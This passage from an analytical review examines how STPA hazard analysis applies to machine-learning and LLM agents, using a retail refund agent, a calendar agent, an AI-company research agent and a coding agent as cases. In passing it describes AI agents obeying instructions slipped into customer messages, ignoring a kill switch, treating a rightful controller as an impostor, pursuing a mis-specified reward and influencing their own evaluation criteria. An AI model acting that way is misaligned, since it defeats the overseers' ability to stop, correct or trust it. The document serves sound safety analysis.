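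These are real flaws, and Fleming and Leveson found them before anyone had designed the system, but the plan named all the parties. STECA tests whether a document is consistent and supplies the parts that a control loop needs, so a controller the document never mentions can appear only as a blank. If the retailer's concept described just the agent and the supervisor, the entry for the agent's control algorithm would be empty. Whoever filled it in would have to write "a language model" and might then ask who supplies it and who can change it, but the form does not require those questions. The evidence also comes from one industry. *Early Concept Development and Safety Analysis of Future Transportation Systems* (Fleming and Leveson, 2016) lists extending the method to other kinds of transport as a goal for later research.

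*Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, a Dalhousie University thesis, proposes 15 tests of whether an STPA is comprehensive, accurate and credible. The tests cover every step of STPA and draw on ideas about validation from related fields. Two preliminary studies in the thesis found that researchers seldom validate their hazard analyses and that practitioners find validation difficult because they lack clear guidance. STPA experts interviewed about the framework liked having guidance for each step and found some of the more theoretical tests interesting. Their approval suggests that the tests make sense to experienced analysts, but the interviews did not measure how often the tests would catch a missing controller. Measuring that would require removing controllers from finished analyses and seeing whether reviewers using the tests noticed.

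### Asking people outside the design team

Analysts can also find what a diagram lacks by showing it to people with different knowledge of the system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people have written out from the law and does not use machine learning. The municipality describes it in a public algorithm register, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the control structure someone could reconstruct from that register.

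Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two employees of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the municipality, and two people from civil society organizations. Six of them joined one of two three-hour mapping workshops, one for municipal staff and one for everyone else. The researchers handed out a preliminary map, drawn mainly from the register, and a worksheet with 11 questions, including what was missing from the map and where the participants would place themselves on it. Participants spent 40 minutes working alone to mark up the map and another 40 comparing notes. The researchers then merged the six maps into one and carried out the STPA themselves.

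Each group added what it knew from its own work. Municipal staff supplied the political levels above the tool, starting with the aldermen, who commission it and decide whether to approve it. The civil society participants added complaint routes missing from the register, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked whether the municipality's risk assessments still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff contributed the fewest items, among them counsellors and youth organizations that citizens can turn to. They doubted that a map suited their work, which starts from what happens to a person. One remarked that the link between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

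Some of these contributions led to loss scenarios. One civil society participant could not tell from the register how the municipality would handle complaints in practice, and another asked what was in the incident reports that went to Avola's developer. The researchers developed this into a scenario with a missing feedback path, in which staff deal with complaints one by one, nobody looks for patterns, and the developer never learns of a recurring error.

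de Troya and colleagues conclude that participants helped them identify hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone. That is a low bar, since the register is a brief public summary. They did not compare the result with an STPA by experienced analysts who had full access to the municipality. Nor did all the new information come from the workshops. The researchers also read an internal assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, and it was this document that revealed that nobody was tracking error rates. The workshops seem to have been most useful for producing questions, which the researchers could then take to the documents.

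The choice of participants also left gaps. No caseworkers or benefit applicants took part, so the map shows the people closest to the decisions only as others see them. The researchers did not involve Avola's developers either, because the study focused mainly on the register. Like the model supplier in the refund example, the developer is an outside company whose changes alter how the tool behaves. The map includes the company, but the civil society participants had to ask which body holds it to account, and nobody from the company was there to answer.

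## Machine-learning components as controllers, and the causes of their unsafe actions

After drawing every controller and listing every unsafe control action, an analyst must still find what could cause each action for the coverage claim to hold (premise 5). Until then, the analyst can treat a controller as a box that gives commands. Explaining an unsafe command usually requires looking inside the box, which is harder when engineers trained the controller instead of programming it.

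### Two kinds of loss scenario

In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a loss scenario describes how an unsafe control action comes about or how a safe one is badly executed. In the refund system, a forged return label that misleads the agent can cause an unsafe control action, while a payment system that pays the same refund twice executes a safe one badly.

To find these causes, analysts have traditionally used a diagram of the control loop with possible causes written beside each part. In the version that Thomas reproduces, the causes beside the controller are flaws in how people created or changed its control algorithm, and a process model that is inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect. The causes elsewhere in the loop are missing or late feedback, inaccurate measurements, conflicting commands from another controller, failed components, unexpected disturbances and changes over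 time. Barrett and colleagues, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, subdivide the flaws in a control algorithm. Designers may specify the wrong algorithm, programmers may implement the right one badly, or the controlled process may change until the algorithm no longer suits it.

The diagram is a set of reminders, with no argument that it includes every cause. Thomas repeats a complaint from practitioners that searching for scenarios "feels ad-hoc" compared with searching for UCAs.

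### Thomas's formal scenarios

In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) starts the search for causes from a fixed set of four broad scenarios. The analyst writes them for a single unsafe control action (UCA), with one scenario for each part of the control loop. Thomas explains the method more fully in a longer set of slides. For the UCA "the refund agent issues a refund that the retailer does not owe", the four scenarios might look like this:

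| Class | Part of the loop | Scenario | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | The agent's input correctly shows that the retailer does not owe the money, but the agent pays | The agent makes an exception for an angry customer |
| 2 | Feedback and other input | The retailer does not owe the money, but the agent's input does not adequately show this | The warehouse records a return without opening the parcel, which is empty |
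| 3 | Path of the command | The agent does not issue a refund, but the payment system receives a command to pay one | A network fault delivers an old command a second time |
| 4 | Controlled process | The payment system receives no command, but pays a refund | The payment system pays all waiting claims when it loses contact with the agent |

Classes 1 and 2 make up the handbook's first kind of scenario, and classes 3 and 4 the second. If the UCA is that the agent fails to issue a refund, classes 3 and 4 are reversed, so the agent issues the refund but the payment system either never receives the command or receives it and does not pay. Four classes for each of the four types of UCA make 16 templates, which software can fill in from the UCA table.

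Thomas writes that this structure "can enable mathematical proofs" of coverage, but his slides contain none. The proof for the four classes is short. Suppose the payment system pays a refund that the retailer does not owe. If the agent issued the refund, its input either correctly showed that the money was not owed (class 1) or did not (class 2). If the agent did not issue it, the payment system either received a command anyway (class 3) or paid without one (class 4). The classes can overlap, because one input may be right while another is wrong, but together they cover every such payment.

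Like the proof for the four types, this one depends on the earlier steps. For example, if no UCA in the table covers a payment system exposing customers' card numbers, none of the 16 templates will lead the analyst to that danger.

After identifying the broad scenarios, the analyst looks for solutions before looking for detailed causes. In the shorter set of slides, analysts refine a scenario only if they have not found a solution. Thomas illustrates the benefit with the Mars Polar Lander. In the class 1 scenario, the computer shuts off the engines even though the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air. An obvious remedy is to forbid the shutdown unless the software has an active landing signal at that moment. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this requirement, and the safety assessors missed the omission because they relied on methods for finding failures.

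The analyst then refines the scenarios by asking why they might happen. The quick way is to ask people who know the system, which on one real project took less than 15 minutes. For more rigour, Thomas provides a general model of a controller with six places to look:

- its responsibilities
- its control algorithm
- its process model
- how it interprets input to update that model
- its internal state or mode
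- its other inputs

If the refund agent wrongly believes that goods have come back, the analyst asks how the belief arose. The agent may have assumed it from the start, drawn it from a misleading message, or failed to revise it when the warehouse reported an empty parcel. This part of the search covers only what happens inside the controller, so the analyst investigates the source of a misleading message under class 2.

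For class 2, Thomas works backwards from a component's specification. If the lander's touchdown sensor was working as specified when it falsely reported a landing, its input must have been a vibration above the set threshold. Engineers can then ask what could shake the legs that hard during descent, which is much more useful than asking what might be wrong with the sensor. One answer is the unfolding of the legs.

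The proof of coverage doesn't extend to these detailed causes. Thomas ends his lists of places to look in a controller, causes of bad feedback and causes of badly transmitted commands with "Etc." His list of causes of vibration in the air names the unfolding legs and forces from the parachute, and also ends with "Etc." An analyst who didn't know that a parachute can shake the legs could work through all four classes without finding that cause.

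Thomas lists 14 evaluations of the method since 2016, in fields including nuclear power, aviation, cars and software. He reports that every one revealed critical scenarios people had previously overlooked. He also reports that industry trials exposed catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems after certification, shortly before the aircraft went into operation. This is his own account, and the slides give no counts of what the method found or missed. The discoveries are good evidence that the earlier analyses were incomplete, but they do not show how much the new method misses. Thomas also says, without giving figures, that the results depend less on who does the analysis. He acknowledges that the extra rules take longer to teach.

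### What training does to the two standard explanations

The two standard explanations for an unsafe command are a wrong process model and a flawed control algorithm. In a conventional program, engineers can find the process model and the control algorithm in the code. For example, one variable might record whether a lander is on the ground, and a few lines of code might shut off the engines when it is.

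A neural network has no such division, because the same weights help to interpret the input and to choose the output. Weights are the adjustable numbers in the network's calculation, which training changes until the outputs score well. Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as its understanding of the process, acquired through training and later fine-tuning. For the refund agent, the order record and the conversation also matter, because they contain the details of the current case. Its "belief" that a parcel has come back is therefore somewhere in the combination of weights and text. Engineers can ask the agent what it believes, but the answer is another output of the same network and may not reflect what determines its payments.

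A specification for a trained component can describe the behaviour developers want and the training they used, but it does not contain the rule the network learned. Barrett and colleagues describe a case in which developers want an AI to pursue a goal X, but the reward used in training measures something slightly different, X′. If the tests do not separate the two, the AI can pass them all and then pursue X′ in conditions where the goals diverge. Similarly, the retailer's operations team can write into the agent's instructions that returned goods must be in "reasonable condition", but the supplier's training strongly influences what the agent takes that to mean.

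A small edit to an AI agent's instructions can also change behavior that the edit was not meant to affect. Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in private chats. Staff add a keyword to the agent's instructions, expecting it to catch one more kind of threat. The agent may instead flag far too many conversations, or become worse at detecting threats in general. The staff could not predict which of these will happen by reading the new instructions.

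Thomas's four classes still apply because they depend only on what enters and leaves each part of the loop. An analyst can write "the record shows no return, and the agent pays" without knowing anything about the network. Refining that scenario is harder, because the analyst can still inspect the agent's written responsibilities and its other inputs, but not its control algorithm, its process model or how it interprets input. The analyst can guess that the agent accepts a tracking number as proof of return, and test that guess. A test may confirm it, but testing cannot show that the agent has no other flaws.

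Working backwards from a specification fails too. Suppose the agent uses an image model to decide whether a customer's photo shows a damaged product, and the model outputs "damaged". The lander's sensor had a precisely defined trigger, a vibration above the threshold. The photos that could trigger the model's output include pictures of damaged products, but perhaps also edited pictures, reflections on glass and products that are meant to look worn. Nobody has a description of the whole set. Thomas recommends separating failures from normal operation, but this is difficult when the specification does not define the correct output for every photo.

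### Inputs that no table of contexts can exhaust

If Thomas's five variables are the right ones, his 324 contexts cover every situation the train-door controller needs to distinguish. But the refund agent reads free text, and a message of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10,000^100 = 10^400 forms. Most would be nonsense, and an analyst would sort the rest into groups, such as messages that say the goods are in the post.

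Grouping is safe only if the controller treats every message in a group the same way. Engineers can check this in an ordinary program by seeing which fields the code reads. But a language model may respond to anything in the message, including its language, its politeness, a claim that the customer is a lawyer, or instructions to the agent. If the analyst adds ten yes-or-no properties of this kind to the 16 contexts for issuing a refund, the total rises to 16 × 2^10 = 16,384 contexts, and nothing in the procedure would show that ten properties are enough.

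For this command, the difficulty is smaller than the numbers suggest. Whether a refund is hazardous depends on whether the retailer owes the money, not on how polite the message is. The extra properties mostly add conditions under which the agent might decide wrongly, so they are causes of a UCA already in the table and belong more to premise 5 than to premise 4.

This separation no longer holds if the agent can also write its own replies. Suppose it tells a customer to post back a laptop whose battery has begun to swell. The hazard depends on a fact about batteries that the returns policy may not mention, and other conversations will bring in other facts, so the list of hazardous contexts has no natural end. Harel (2026) objects more broadly that STPA assumes designers can largely identify hazardous scenarios in advance, and that the growing complexity of systems of people and machines exposes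 this as a fundamental limitation. The objection seems right for controllers that read and write free text.

### Bringing development into the analysis

Training can introduce a flaw into a network, but a diagram of the finished system may not show that stage of development. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often driverless vehicles. The analysts modeled development as well as operation in only two of the papers, and none of them analyzed the internal workings of the machine-learning model.

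Qi and colleagues propose an extended method, DeepSTPA, to fill both gaps. They add control loops for preparing the data or the simulated environment, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it. They also divide the network into its layers. Their main example is a car's emergency brake, controlled by a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives rewards for good results. They compared their analysis with an existing STPA of an emergency braking system.

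The development loops produced UCAs that could not be derived from the original diagram. For example, a developer may write a reward function that leaves out some of the brake's secondary goals, so that the trained network performs badly on the road. The loops are a useful addition, but they repair premise 2 at least as much as premise 5, because the developer was missing from the diagram and an analyst using ordinary STPA could have added one.

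The division into layers is less convincing. Qi and colleagues record as a UCA that one layer examines the image through too large a window and so extracts too little information. Under the handbook's definitions, this is a cause of a bad braking command rather than a UCA, because the window size is a design setting that no controller issues while the car is moving. Another of their UCAs is a gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and its true value. The causes they list are poor generalisation, the difficulty of balancing new actions against proven ones, the need for many training examples, and infrequent rewards. These are well-known difficulties of reinforcement learning in general. Like the bare heading "sensor failure" that Leveson and Thomas warn against, they don't describe a situation in which this car fails to brake.

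Qi and colleagues rate ordinary STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", though DeepSTPA takes more time and effort. They assigned these ratings themselves and give no counts. They explain that a diagram with more control actions yields more UCAs and more causes, which is a reason to expect a longer list. They also say that a more complete list of causes would require experts in reinforcement learning, so the extended method depends on expertise just as the original does.

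### Guidelines and prompts for AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon took a gentler approach in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). They applied STPA to three real cases and concluded that its concepts and steps apply readily to AI systems. They drew on this work to write PHASE, a guideline that translates STPA's terms for people who analyse AI, and revised it after a pilot with students on a graduate course in responsible AI. They credit PHASE with helping analysts consider the social setting of a system, trace each finding to its source, and account for changes over time. Traceability makes an analysis easier to criticise, since a reviewer can follow a safety requirement back to the loss it is meant to prevent. All three benefits are good reasons to use PHASE, but none implies that the analyst has found every cause.

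The table of prompts by Barrett and colleagues is more specific. Analysts use it in the last step of STPA to look for causes. Each row connects a way of losing control to a characteristic of AI, such as deception, awareness of its situation, or knowledge broader than its controller's. The accompanying scenarios include an AI that acts faster than a person can respond and staff who overestimate what the AI can do. They also include one that an engineer trained on aircraft brakes might well not think of, in which an AI evades a command by treating its rightful controller as an impostor.

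One row shows why Thomas's classes are still useful alongside the prompts. The command is a kill switch, and the danger is that the AI has its own goals and obeys only when doing so serves them. Barrett and colleagues classify this as an unsafe control action caused by a flaw in the human controller's process model. That is defensible if the human withholds the command because they wrongly trust the AI. But if the human presses the switch and the AI ignores it, the command was correct and the controlled process did not respond, which is class 4. The two cases need different remedies. Better information could help a supervisor who does not know that the refund agent needs stopping, but if the agent ignores the supervisor, there needs to be a way to cut off its access to the payment system.

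Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on the invented bomb-threat monitor. They found the framework easy to apply and many of its rows relevant. They did not compare the result with an analysis done without the prompts, so the trial does not show how many causes the prompts added. They call the table preliminary and non-exhaustive, and say they know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee finding every hazard.

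Their table is also limited to one arrangement, in which a human controls a process that contains an AI, during operation. They list several cases that they have not fully addressed:

- systems with several AI agents
- AI systems that improve themselves or modify their own training or architecture
- systems in which no single controller exists
- controllers that combine humans and AI

The prompts also exclude automated controllers that are AI. In the retailer's case, they suit the supervisor's control over the agent but were not written for the agent's control over the payment system. An analyst could borrow some of them, such as those about misjudged goals, but would have to work out without guidance how an AI could misunderstand a payment.

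### Safeguards that work without a list of causes

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, treat the machine-learning model as an unreliable component and concentrate on what to build around it. Their example is an assistant that recommends hiking trails, which they analyzed with a language model's help at each step. They identified 20 stakeholders and 145 losses, and derived 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They would not have expected some of the hazards, such as the assistant recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

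They then looked for safeguards, which STPA counts as controllers, and found 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard they explored. One was a dashboard for monitoring the assistant. When they applied the later steps of STPA to their new design, they found that nobody was responsible for checking the dashboard, and that an operator might stop paying attention after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator. They didn't need to know why the model makes mistakes to design these safeguards or to find and fix the problems with them.

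Hong and colleagues explored safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards in their example: poor personalization, the lack of central monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. The three did not include sending people out in dangerous conditions. They also analysed only one control action, in which data scientists change the model or its instructions. In one resulting scenario, the data scientists rely too much on a new version without checking how it works with the rest of the system. This scenario is plausible, but it is little help in identifying what would go wrong on a trail.

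Their approach still avoids much of the difficulty with premise 5, and it fits Thomas's advice to look for solutions before detailed causes. Suppose the retailer's payment system blocks any refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. The agent may try to pay before the scan because it misreads the policy, because a customer slipped an instruction into a message, or for a reason nobody has thought of. The payment system blocks the refund in each case, so the team doesn't need a complete list of causes for this one condition.

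The check is also a controller, so the analyst has to examine it like any other. If a customer was told to throw away a broken glass, the check would block the refund that the retailer owes, which is H-2. The check also works only where something other than the agent can establish the relevant fact. A scan can show that a parcel arrived, but not whether the product was already broken when the customer opened the box. The retailer may have given that judgement to an AI because it could not write a rule for it, and without a rule the payment system cannot check the agent's answer.

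## LLM agents as controllers and as controlled processes

The retailer's payment system can check refunds because its designers know that the agent will ask for them. But many LLM agents write programs and choose how to combine tools and in what order, so nobody knows in advance every command they will give. This is a problem for STPA because its third step starts from a list of control actions.

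### The agent's two roles

An LLM agent is both a controller and a controlled process, like the automation in an aircraft. Writing about AI in general, Barrett and colleagues say that people train and monitor an AI that is part of a controlled process, and that an AI acting as a controller may make its own decisions to pursue goals it has learned.

Suppose an analyst draws the refund agent only as a controlled process, with arrows to it from the supervisor, the operations team and the supplier. The analyst then asks when suspending the agent or editing its instructions would be unsafe, so all the UCAs and constraints apply to people or companies. The analyst never asks when issuing a refund is unsafe, because the drawing shows no commands from the agent.

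If the analyst draws the agent only as a controller, they ask the four questions about "issue refund", but nobody in the diagram can suspend or correct the agent. The resulting constraint is also hard to use. Engineers can program a brake controller not to brake during takeoff, but they can only train or instruct an LLM agent not to pay refunds that the retailer does not owe, and then test whether it complies. Something else has to enforce the constraint, such as a check in the payment system or a supervisor who receives the right feedback.

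The analyst therefore needs to show the LLM agent as both controller and controlled process in one control structure. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) includes such a structure for a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The model is one of five controllers, along with three software layers and an on-call engineer. One hazard is that a report goes out by email while it still contains validation errors.

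Even the combined drawing is incomplete, because it uses separate arrows for commands, feedback and other information, while the agent receives all three as text. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that a tool's output often joins the text the model is working from and can influence everything it does afterwards. An agent may therefore obey someone who has no command arrow, as when the refund agent follows an instruction in a customer's message. The analyst can record this as misleading input in the last step, but only if they think of it.

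### Actions that nobody listed

Suppose the retailer lets its agent run code on the order database to investigate unusual cases. If the agent has permission to write as well as read, it can also change a delivery date, merge two customers' accounts or mark a thousand orders as returned. None of these actions is in the UCA table, and adding them would not complete it, because the agent's next program may do something else. An analyst who forgets that the agent can change a customer's account can find the omission in the payment system's documentation, but no document lists the programs the agent has yet to write.

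Combinations of tools cause a milder form of the problem. Every tool is on the list, but the order in which the agent uses them may be dangerous. An agent with three tools can make 363 sequences of one to five calls. With ten tools there are 111,110, before counting variations in what the agent writes in each call. The context of a UCA can include earlier actions, so an analyst can write "the agent sends an email after reading private records". Combinations therefore fall under premise 4, that the analyst considers every relevant context. New code seems to break premise 2, because the control structure no longer contains every control action.

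One reply is to use a coarser action, as Leveson and Thomas do with their climb manoeuvre. If "run code" is a single control action, the analyst fills in one row and asks four questions about it. The proof that the four types are exhaustive still applies, since the agent either runs code or does not.

Carlucci and colleagues take this approach in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, where they analyse a coding agent. As a controller, it has only two actions: writing code and executing shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer's operating system. Their UCAs for the agent come to this:

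| Action | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | The agent does not write code for a valid task | The agent writes code with security weaknesses or other harmful content | The agent writes code before it has the full specification, or after someone has cancelled the task | None |
| Execute shell commands | The agent does not run commands that the task needs | The agent runs commands that exceed the scope of the task | None | None |

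The coarser action restores the list but does not reduce the number of unsafe contexts. Thomas's train door example shows why. He has four door commands and 324 contexts, so engineers must judge whether giving a command is hazardous in 4 × 324 = 1,296 cases. An analyst could merge the four commands into one, "operate the doors". Whether that is hazardous depends on which way the doors are to move, so the context must now include the choice of command, a variable with four values. The engineers then have one command to judge in 1,296 contexts, which is as many cases as before.

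For "run code", the corresponding variable is the program, which can take a practically unlimited number of values. Analysts can group programs into categories such as "commands that exceed the scope of the task". This covers every case but, like whether the retailer owes the money, it is too broad to build a safeguard from. Engineers would have to break it down into files, machines, data and permissions, and could miss something. A climb manoeuvre is easier to refine because an aircraft has a fixed set of controls. "Execute shell commands" also describes how the agent acts but not what it does, so it is not much more specific than the label "command", which Leveson and Thomas advise against.

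A shell command that keeps running after someone has cancelled the task would seem to belong in one of the empty cells, under wrong duration. Carlucci and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and do not claim to have found everything, but the example shows that filling in even a two-row table requires someone to think about what commands do.

The analyst can make a more complete list of control actions by listing the requests that the receiving system accepts. Whatever program the refund agent writes, it can affect the payment system only through those requests. If the system accepts only "pay" and "change account", the analyst can put both in the table and examine them properly. This works less well for a database that accepts any query, and hardly at all for a computer on which the agent can run anything. How much of the list the analyst can recover therefore depends on the permissions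 designers grant, which is a reason to grant fewer.

### Rules for data and tool calls

Doshi and colleagues restrict where data may go and the order in which an agent may call its tools. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools to list events, change events and send email. The user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting with the user's consent, but its email about the change tells colleagues about the appointment, even though nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked correctly.

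To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA. They derive losses from what stakeholders value, as in the handbook, and count the other people at the meeting as stakeholders. They then ask which behaviours of the system could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. In the example they arrive at two:

- Emails about an event contain only its essential details, with no private information unless the user has explicitly authorised it.
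- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly tells all the other attendees.

A language model might not follow requirements in this form, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that software can check. The first rule makes the details of an event private to its attendees, treats anything derived from private information as at least as private, and forbids emails from containing data that the recipient is not allowed to see. The second requires one email to each attendee directly after every change to an event.

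Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules. It could block a flow of data or a sequence of calls, require it, allow it without asking the user, or ask the user to confirm it. This requires information about which data are private. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, that would require every tool to carry labels stating what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy.

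Rules of this kind avoid much of the difficulty with unlisted actions. A ban on private data reaching an outsider applies to every sequence of calls, including those no analyst has thought of. But the software has to monitor every route by which data can leave, and the labels have to be right. If the calendar tool labels the medical appointment "public", the rule will let the email through.

Doshi and colleagues checked their proposal by modeling it in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, with a tool that searches for cases that violate a property. The search covered every case up to a fixed size. Without the rules, it quickly found private data leaking into an external email. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. This is good evidence that the rules work for three tools with correct labels. Doshi and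 colleagues had not yet built the software that intercepts calls or measured how many risky interactions their process catches in real workflows.

Their version of STPA also leaves out the control structure and the four types of UCA, so the proof of completeness does not apply to their requirements. In their example, they warn that the agent might move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, but both requirements are about notifying people. A UCA table would have included this danger under "given" for the command to change an event. The two requirements are only illustrations, but nothing in the adapted procedure would prompt an analyst to notice what they omit.

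The two rules can also conflict, depending on how strictly developers apply them. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all email after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent presumably has to list events to find a clash, and the second rule then requires it to send email. Thomas's conflict check is meant to find this kind of conflict. Doshi and colleagues also offer a more flexible policy, which hides unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

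The approach is deliberately limited to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. That reason seems right, and it means the approach's guarantees are hardest to get for agents that write and run their own code.

### A research agent inside an AI company

Mylius (2025) analyses an agent with a much broader job. It helps with research inside an AI company, where it writes code, runs experiments on sensitive intellectual property and browses the web. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so it uses automated monitoring, human auditing and access restrictions. Mylius takes the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

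He keeps the scope narrow because his aim is to demonstrate the method. He lists six losses, all to the company, and analyses one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. He prints four of the 18 hazards and analyses one, that the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities. He takes premise 1 as given, because he assumes that someone has already produced the hazards by threat modelling, the practice of working out who or what might cause harm and how. His analysis covers only the period after deployment, and leaves out the development and testing of the safeguards.

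The hazard's wording narrows the scope further. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system, but this one is an action by a single controller. If a badly configured backup exposed the same code to the public, the company would suffer the loss even though the hazard had not occurred. "Sensitive data is available to outsiders" would cover both cases.

Mylius then follows the handbook's four steps. He lists 14 entities, including people, language models, software and the internet, and places the internet outside the system boundary. He draws one control structure for the whole company and another for the environment the agent works in, then checks the control actions against the four types of unsafe control action (UCA). He publishes the results for four control actions and selects four UCAs as a cross-section, without claiming that they matter most. He writes one loss scenario for each selected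 UCA, such as a shutdown delayed by competitive pressure.

The research agent issues only one of the four control actions in the published tables, a request for stored files. Its code appears mainly as a "solution" that other controllers inspect. The tables treat harmful actions the code might take as contexts in which approving a solution is unsafe. This is a sensible way to avoid listing everything the code might do, but it relies on the inspecting controllers to recognise harmful code.

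Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. He argues that STPA's four questions divide up the search and make unsafe control actions easier to see, and that companies could use STPA to check the coverage of an existing safety case or to build a new one. He does not claim that STPA is the only systematic method that could find these causes.

The demonstration supports a weaker conclusion. Mylius found causes that the sketch does not address explicitly, but he says it was not meant to be exhaustive. He did not ask a second team to analyse the same scenario by discussion alone, so nobody knows how many of the causes they would have found. His argument about coverage is still reasonable as a claim about how easily an analysis can be checked. A reviewer can see which of the 18 hazards he pursued and which he left, which is much harder to establish from workshop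 notes.

### A coding agent under three methods

Carlucci and colleagues study a coding agent at a hypothetical frontier AI developer, reconstructed from company publications, legislation and research. They ask whether staff could still constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They assume the company already restricts, monitors and reviews the agent's work.

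Their six losses are intellectual property, adherence to ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They concentrate on the first and the last. Harm to the public is not on the list, because they treat society as a stakeholder at a higher level, affected by what the developer produces. This keeps the analysis manageable, but a regulator would have to start from a different list. They derive eight hazards:

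1. The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
2. The company uses the agent's output without effective independent verification.
3. Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
4. The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
5. The agent's task goes beyond what the company has validated it for.
6. The agent works faster than overseers can detect problems and intervene.
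7. The agent influences the criteria, tools or data that the company uses to evaluate it.
8. The company has come to depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

Carlucci and colleagues apply three methods to this developer. The first is STECA, Fleming's method for analysing a plan before a detailed design exists. They write the concept of operations themselves, using safety frameworks, reports on particular models and enacted laws, because no AI company publishes one. From this they build a control structure with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and mark anything the sources do not specify as absent. They compare the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and treat whatever they cannot verify as something the company should disclose.

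STECA produces about 50 findings on completeness and consistency. The public sources are fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement but much less so about who is in charge. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
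- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The second and fourth are duties under a Californian law, SB 53. The sources also describe four mechanisms that enforce policies but don't identify who writes those policies, and they name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can scale it back. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned these jobs without publishing the fact. The findings are about what an outsider can verify, and they are convincing on that point.

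The STPA itself uses a much smaller structure, with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. Seven control actions yield 22 UCAs. In the one discussed most, the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for an internal decision, or the warning may have reached them late. In both cases the delay makes a correct command ineffective, even though every part may be working. STECA would not show this, since it can establish that a stop command exists without working out what happens when it comes late.

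A language model helped generate about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance grouped them into 35 general ones. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. The table of general scenarios has a weak spot where the agent is the controller. It links the UCA in which the agent writes harmful code to only one scenario, in which a controller trusts a process too much and stops scrutinising its output. That scenario could explain why a person misses the harmful code, but hardly why the agent writes it. A more suitable scenario, in which output that is safe by itself creates a weakness when combined with the existing system, is linked only to the agent's failure to write code. This looks like a sorting error, which readers can find because STPA requires analysts to record which UCA each scenario explains.

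The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), starts from everyday work. The analyst describes a system as a set of activities, asks how the results of each normally vary, and looks for harmful combinations even when nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues model six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing it and setting policies, and find four patterns:

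- **Controls that loosen together.** The same policies shape how developers, reviewers and monitors work. Under pressure to be productive, people relax each control slightly, and all of them move in the same direction.
- **A sudden change of model.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, while its monitoring still suits the old model.
- **Code that becomes its own standard.** As the agent's code and tests accumulate, the company increasingly judges new work against a baseline that the agent helped to write.
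- **Reviews anchored by explanations.** Reviewers read the agent's account of its code alongside the code, and tend to confirm the account instead of judging the code independently.

These patterns are plausible, but FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They also had to drop its usual assumption that technology varies little, and they note that FRAM does not suit an agent that deliberately works against its controls. The patterns partly overlap with the STPA's general scenarios, which include excessive trust and staff gradually getting used to warning signs. FRAM adds the connection between controls. An analyst who examines one UCA at a time may see that reviewers have become less careful without seeing that the monitoring has loosened for the same reason.

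Carlucci and colleagues recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although for practical reasons they ran the three in parallel. The order matters for premise 2. In the STECA, they found no named holder of the authority to reroute work to a weaker, trusted model. In the STPA, the safety team has a command to replace the agent's output with a trusted model's response. The STPA therefore covers what happens if the team uses this command wrongly, but it assumes that someone has the authority to use it, which the STECA left unresolved.

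## Several controllers with authority over one AI system

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyzes a coding agent for which a safety team and a software engineer each have their own commands. Each command has a separate row in the UCA table, and the analyst asks STPA's four questions about one row at a time. But a command that is safe by itself can become dangerous because of what another controller is doing, or has stopped doing, at that moment.

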